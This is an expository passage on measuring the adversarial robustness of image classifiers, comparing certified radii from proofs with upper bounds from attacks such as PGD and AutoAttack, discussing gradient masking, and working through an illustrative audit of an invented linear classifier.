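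The length of a successful perturbation from a subspace is an upper bound on both the subspace margin and the full margin. The certified radius of a full ball is a lower bound on both. A certificate that covers only the subspace does not bound the full margin. For a test set and a fixed perturbation budget, robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Noise tests estimate how often noise causes failures, but they give no lower bound on the margin. If adding noise changes the predicted class, the length of that noise vector is an upper bound on the margin, as with any successful perturbation.

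An attack that succeeds inside a certified radius proves the certificate false, so researchers also use attacks to look for errors in their certificates. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) did this with PGD on a regression task with rotated digits. For 82 inputs, the attack needed a perturbation 3.4 times the certified radius on average. That average excludes another 18 inputs, for which the attack reached its search limit without succeeding. A failed search cannot prove a certificate correct, although the paper calls those 18 certificates "definitively sound".

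### The same norm and the same classifier

Comparisons between certificates and attacks often mix norms. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots ℓ2 certificates beside accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and interprets the gap at small budgets as confirming that certificates are pessimistic. It attributes the wider gap at large budgets to the difficulty of turning ℓ2 guarantees into ℓ∞ performance. The two curves bound the same quantity only if the ℓ2 radius is first converted to an ℓ∞ radius, for example by dividing it by √d, where d is the input dimension.

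Another mistake is to check a randomised smoothing certificate by attacking the base classifier, because the certificate applies only to the majority vote. Suppose the base is the toy classifier, except that it gives the wrong answer inside a ball of radius 0.01 centred 0.05 from the input. An attack on the base succeeds at a distance of just over 0.04. But if the noise has standard deviation 0.2, fewer than one noisy copy in a million lands in the ball, so the vote's certified radius is still practically 0.2. Both results are correct, because they describe different classifiers. For the same reason, a failed attack on the base doesn't show whether the vote is robust. An attack on the vote has to average its gradients over many noisy copies at each step.

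### Masked gradients

If the shortest adversarial perturbation an attack finds is much longer than the certified radius, the proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both. Attacks are often weak because of gradient masking, where the classifier's gradients do not lead an attack to the decision boundary even when it is close.

Multiplying the toy classifier's score by 1,000 makes PGD fail, even though the boundary and the margin of 0.2 stay the same. The input now scores 400, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so PGD on this loss stays at its starting point. DeepFool instead divides the score by the length of the score's gradient, 400/2,000, and still finds the boundary at a distance of 0.2.

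Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can mask gradients, and a remedy for each:

| Cause | Remedy for the attacker |
|---|---|
| A processing step has no useful derivative | Run the step as usual, but use the derivative of a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| The defence changes the input or network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
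| A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode | Search over a new variable that gives the same results without the chain |

They also list warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
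- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each sign means that an attack has missed existing perturbations. Perturbations transferred from other networks can test for the second sign, which is why Johnson and Rim used them to check their defence. Even if none of the five signs appears, the gradients may not be useful.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

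### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with steps of size 2ε. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
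2. Auto-PGD with a second loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB uses gradients to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the class.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

In its basic form, the second loss is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

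The table shows accuracy (%) under each attack for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. The last column gives the accuracy that each network's developers had reported.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, second loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
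| CIFAR-10, defence A | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, defence B | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| MNIST, trained for certificates | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |

Defence A appears highly robust under the first attack but has no robustness under the second. Defence B's results contain a warning sign: the attack that doesn't use gradients did better than all three that do. Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

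AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence that combines several resolutions and layers had a reported accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 in tests that included AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence masked gradients, and an attack adapted to it reduced its accuracy to 11 percent. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) built a random ensemble that kept about 91 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and also attributed this to gradient masking. The version of AutoAttack for random classifiers contains only gradient attacks, so it lacks the gradient-free attack that is most likely to expose masking. RobustBench therefore lists each model's lowest known accuracy beside its AutoAttack score, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022)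 describes.

### Loose proofs and exact verification

The small ReLU network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds has a gap that comes entirely from the proof. The bounds certify it up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.067, but the shortest attack needs 0.1. Its final score is the toy score minus ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and checking the two states of that ReLU separately closes the gap:

1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU returns zero and the final score is the toy score. Its weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), so a budget of ε lowers it by at most 4ε.
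2. If x₁ > x₂, subtracting x₁ − x₂ changes the weights to (0, 2, 1, 1). These also add up to 4, so the score again falls by at most 4ε.
3. The score starts at 0.4, so it stays positive in both cases for any ε below 0.1.

With many ReLUs there are too many cases to check, so exact verification is practical only for small networks.

For larger networks, the upper bound on robust accuracy from a good attack is sometimes close to the lower bound from a good proof. The MNIST network in the table has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Under AutoAttack, it still classified 93.96 percent of the test images correctly, so at most 0.64 percent of them are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked.

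When the bounds are far apart, improving each method separately can show which one gave a loose bound. If more restarts, another loss or a black-box attack finds a shorter perturbation, the original attack was weak. If a proof that uses more computation certifies a larger radius, the first proof was loose. If neither bound changes, the cause remains unknown. Running both methods on a network small enough for exact verification can then show which one tends to miss the true margin, though a larger network may behave differently.

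### Local Lipschitz bounds

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tighten Lipschitz certificates by bounding the network's slope only within a small ball around the input:

1. Bound how far the value entering each hidden unit can move while the input stays in the ball.
2. From that range, bound the slope of the unit's activation function.
3. Use these slopes to bound the next layer, and continue to the output. This gives a local Lipschitz constant L.
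4. Compute the certified radius from L in the usual way. If it is larger than the ball's radius, use the ball's radius instead, because L is valid only inside the ball.

Each image's certificate was the largest one found using balls with ℓ2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2. On 20 MNIST images, the mean certified radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the 0.00199 obtained by multiplying the layers' constants. Most of this improvement was already present with the largest ball, where L was the same for all 20 images to within rounding and the certificates were 3.9 times as large as those from multiplying the constants. Smaller balls added a further factor of about 1.6.

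There is still a large gap between the certificates and the attack results. Under PGD with a radius of 0.5, about 41 times the mean certified radius, the network misclassified only 4.25 percent of the test set. Even at a radius of 1/256 it misclassified 1.87 percent, probably mostly images that it also got wrong without an attack.

Much of this gap probably comes from the proof. The average bound on L fell from 60 to about 7 as the ball shrank from 1/2 to 1/256, although the network could actually be steeper farther from the images. The attack may also have been weak, since it used only one kind of PGD with 40 steps. Finding the shortest successful attack on the same 20 images would give an upper bound to compare with each certificate.

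### Certificates for image segmentation

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks that assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. Each pixel's class has its own certified radius, but an attacker has to share one budget, ε, among all the pixels. If the network has a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, the squared radii of the pixels whose class changes add up to at most ε².

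Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.5. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.14, and adding the fourth gives 0.30, which is more than the squared budget of 0.25. At most three answers can change, even though the budget exceeds every radius. Sorting the pixels from smallest radius to largest and adding the squares in that order gives this limit for a whole image.

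To test the certificates, Massena and colleagues ran three attacks on 500 photographs of pets and kept the most damaging result for each photograph. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grew with the perturbation budget. They give three reasons: the bounds are tight only for small budgets, the proof allows output changes that no real perturbation can produce, and the attacks may miss the worst perturbation. The experiment does not measure how much of the gap comes from the loose proof and how much from the imperfect attacks.

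On the same network, randomised smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image before it certified more pixels than the Lipschitz certificate. This is a useful comparison of computation, but it does not show which proof comes closer to the original network's true margin, because smoothing turns the network into a different classifier.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They describe an invented linear classifier for grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, an enlarged version of the toy classifier. Its weights alternate between 1/16 and −1/16 like the squares of a chessboard, which gives ‖w‖₂ = 2. The input is nearly mid-grey and has a score of 0.4. The auditor treats the classifier as an unknown network:

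1. Fix the norm and the budget, here an ℓ2 length of 0.5.
2. Add 2,000 random perturbations of length 0.5. Each typically moves the score by only 0.5 × 2/32 ≈ 0.03, so all of them pass. The failure rate is below 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence.
3. Choose subspaces of equal size, here 64 dimensions, from several bases.
4. Run DeepFool in each subspace and record the length of the perturbation.
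5. Attack without restriction, using several methods, and keep the shortest successful perturbation.
6. Compute a certificate. Suppose the software multiplies layer bounds and gets a Lipschitz constant of 4, twice the true value. The certified radius is then 0.4/4 = 0.1.
7. Put the lower and upper bounds side by side.

| Directions | Certified radius | Shortest attack | Attack within the budget? |
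|---|---|---|---|
| Central block of 8 by 8 pixels | 0.1 | 0.80 | No |
| 64 random directions | 0.1 | about 0.80 | No |
| 64 leading principal components | 0.1 | 4.0 | No |
| 64 lowest-frequency DCT waves | 0.1 | 24 | No |
| 64 highest-frequency DCT waves | 0.1 | 0.21 | Yes |
| All 1,024 directions | 0.1 | 0.20 | Yes |

(The principal-component row assumes that those components contain 5 percent of the weight vector's length. The low-frequency value ignores the limits on pixel values, which no perturbation that long could respect.)

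An auditor who stopped after the first four rows would have found no failure within the budget, but high-frequency waves cause one at less than half the budget. The random-direction result was already a sign of this. By the √(d/m) rule, the margin in 64 random directions is about √(1,024/64) = 4 times the full margin, so a margin of 0.80 in those directions suggests a full margin of about 0.2.

The classifier is vulnerable at a perturbation budget of 0.5 and provably robust in every direction below 0.1. At 0.15, the auditor cannot tell whether it is robust. A tight enough Lipschitz bound would prove that it is, because the true constant of 2 gives a certified radius of 0.2.

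Repeating the audit with an ℓ∞ budget gives a larger difference between the bases. The absolute pixel weights add up to 64, so the pixel ℓ∞ margin is 0.4/64 ≈ 0.006, or 1.6/255. In the DCT basis, the absolute weights add up to about 10, so the margin is about 0.04, or 10/255. The classifier therefore withstands every DCT perturbation within a budget of 8/255 but fails against a pixel perturbation of 2/255, a weakness that even a perfect certificate in the DCT basis would not reveal.

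### Weak inputs behind an average

A full audit repeats these steps for many images, and averaging the results can hide the least robust ones. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately created weak inputs by mislabeling 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images. They chose mostly images near a decision boundary and gave each the label of its most likely wrong class. After training, they took the images whose wrong labels the network had learned and searched for small perturbations that made it predict the correct label.

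On an adversarially trained network, the search succeeded for 91.10 percent of these images at 8/255, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82 percent of correctly classified test images. With randomised smoothing, the planted images had a mean certified radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images. No attack succeeded inside a radius certified by smoothing or by a second method based on interval bounds.

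The wrong labels may account for much of the difference, because similar images with correct labels surround each deliberately mislabeled image and keep the decision boundary close to it. The experiment therefore does not measure how robust the least robust ordinary images are. Reporting the smallest certified radii and the shortest successful attacks among ordinary test images would measure this more directly.
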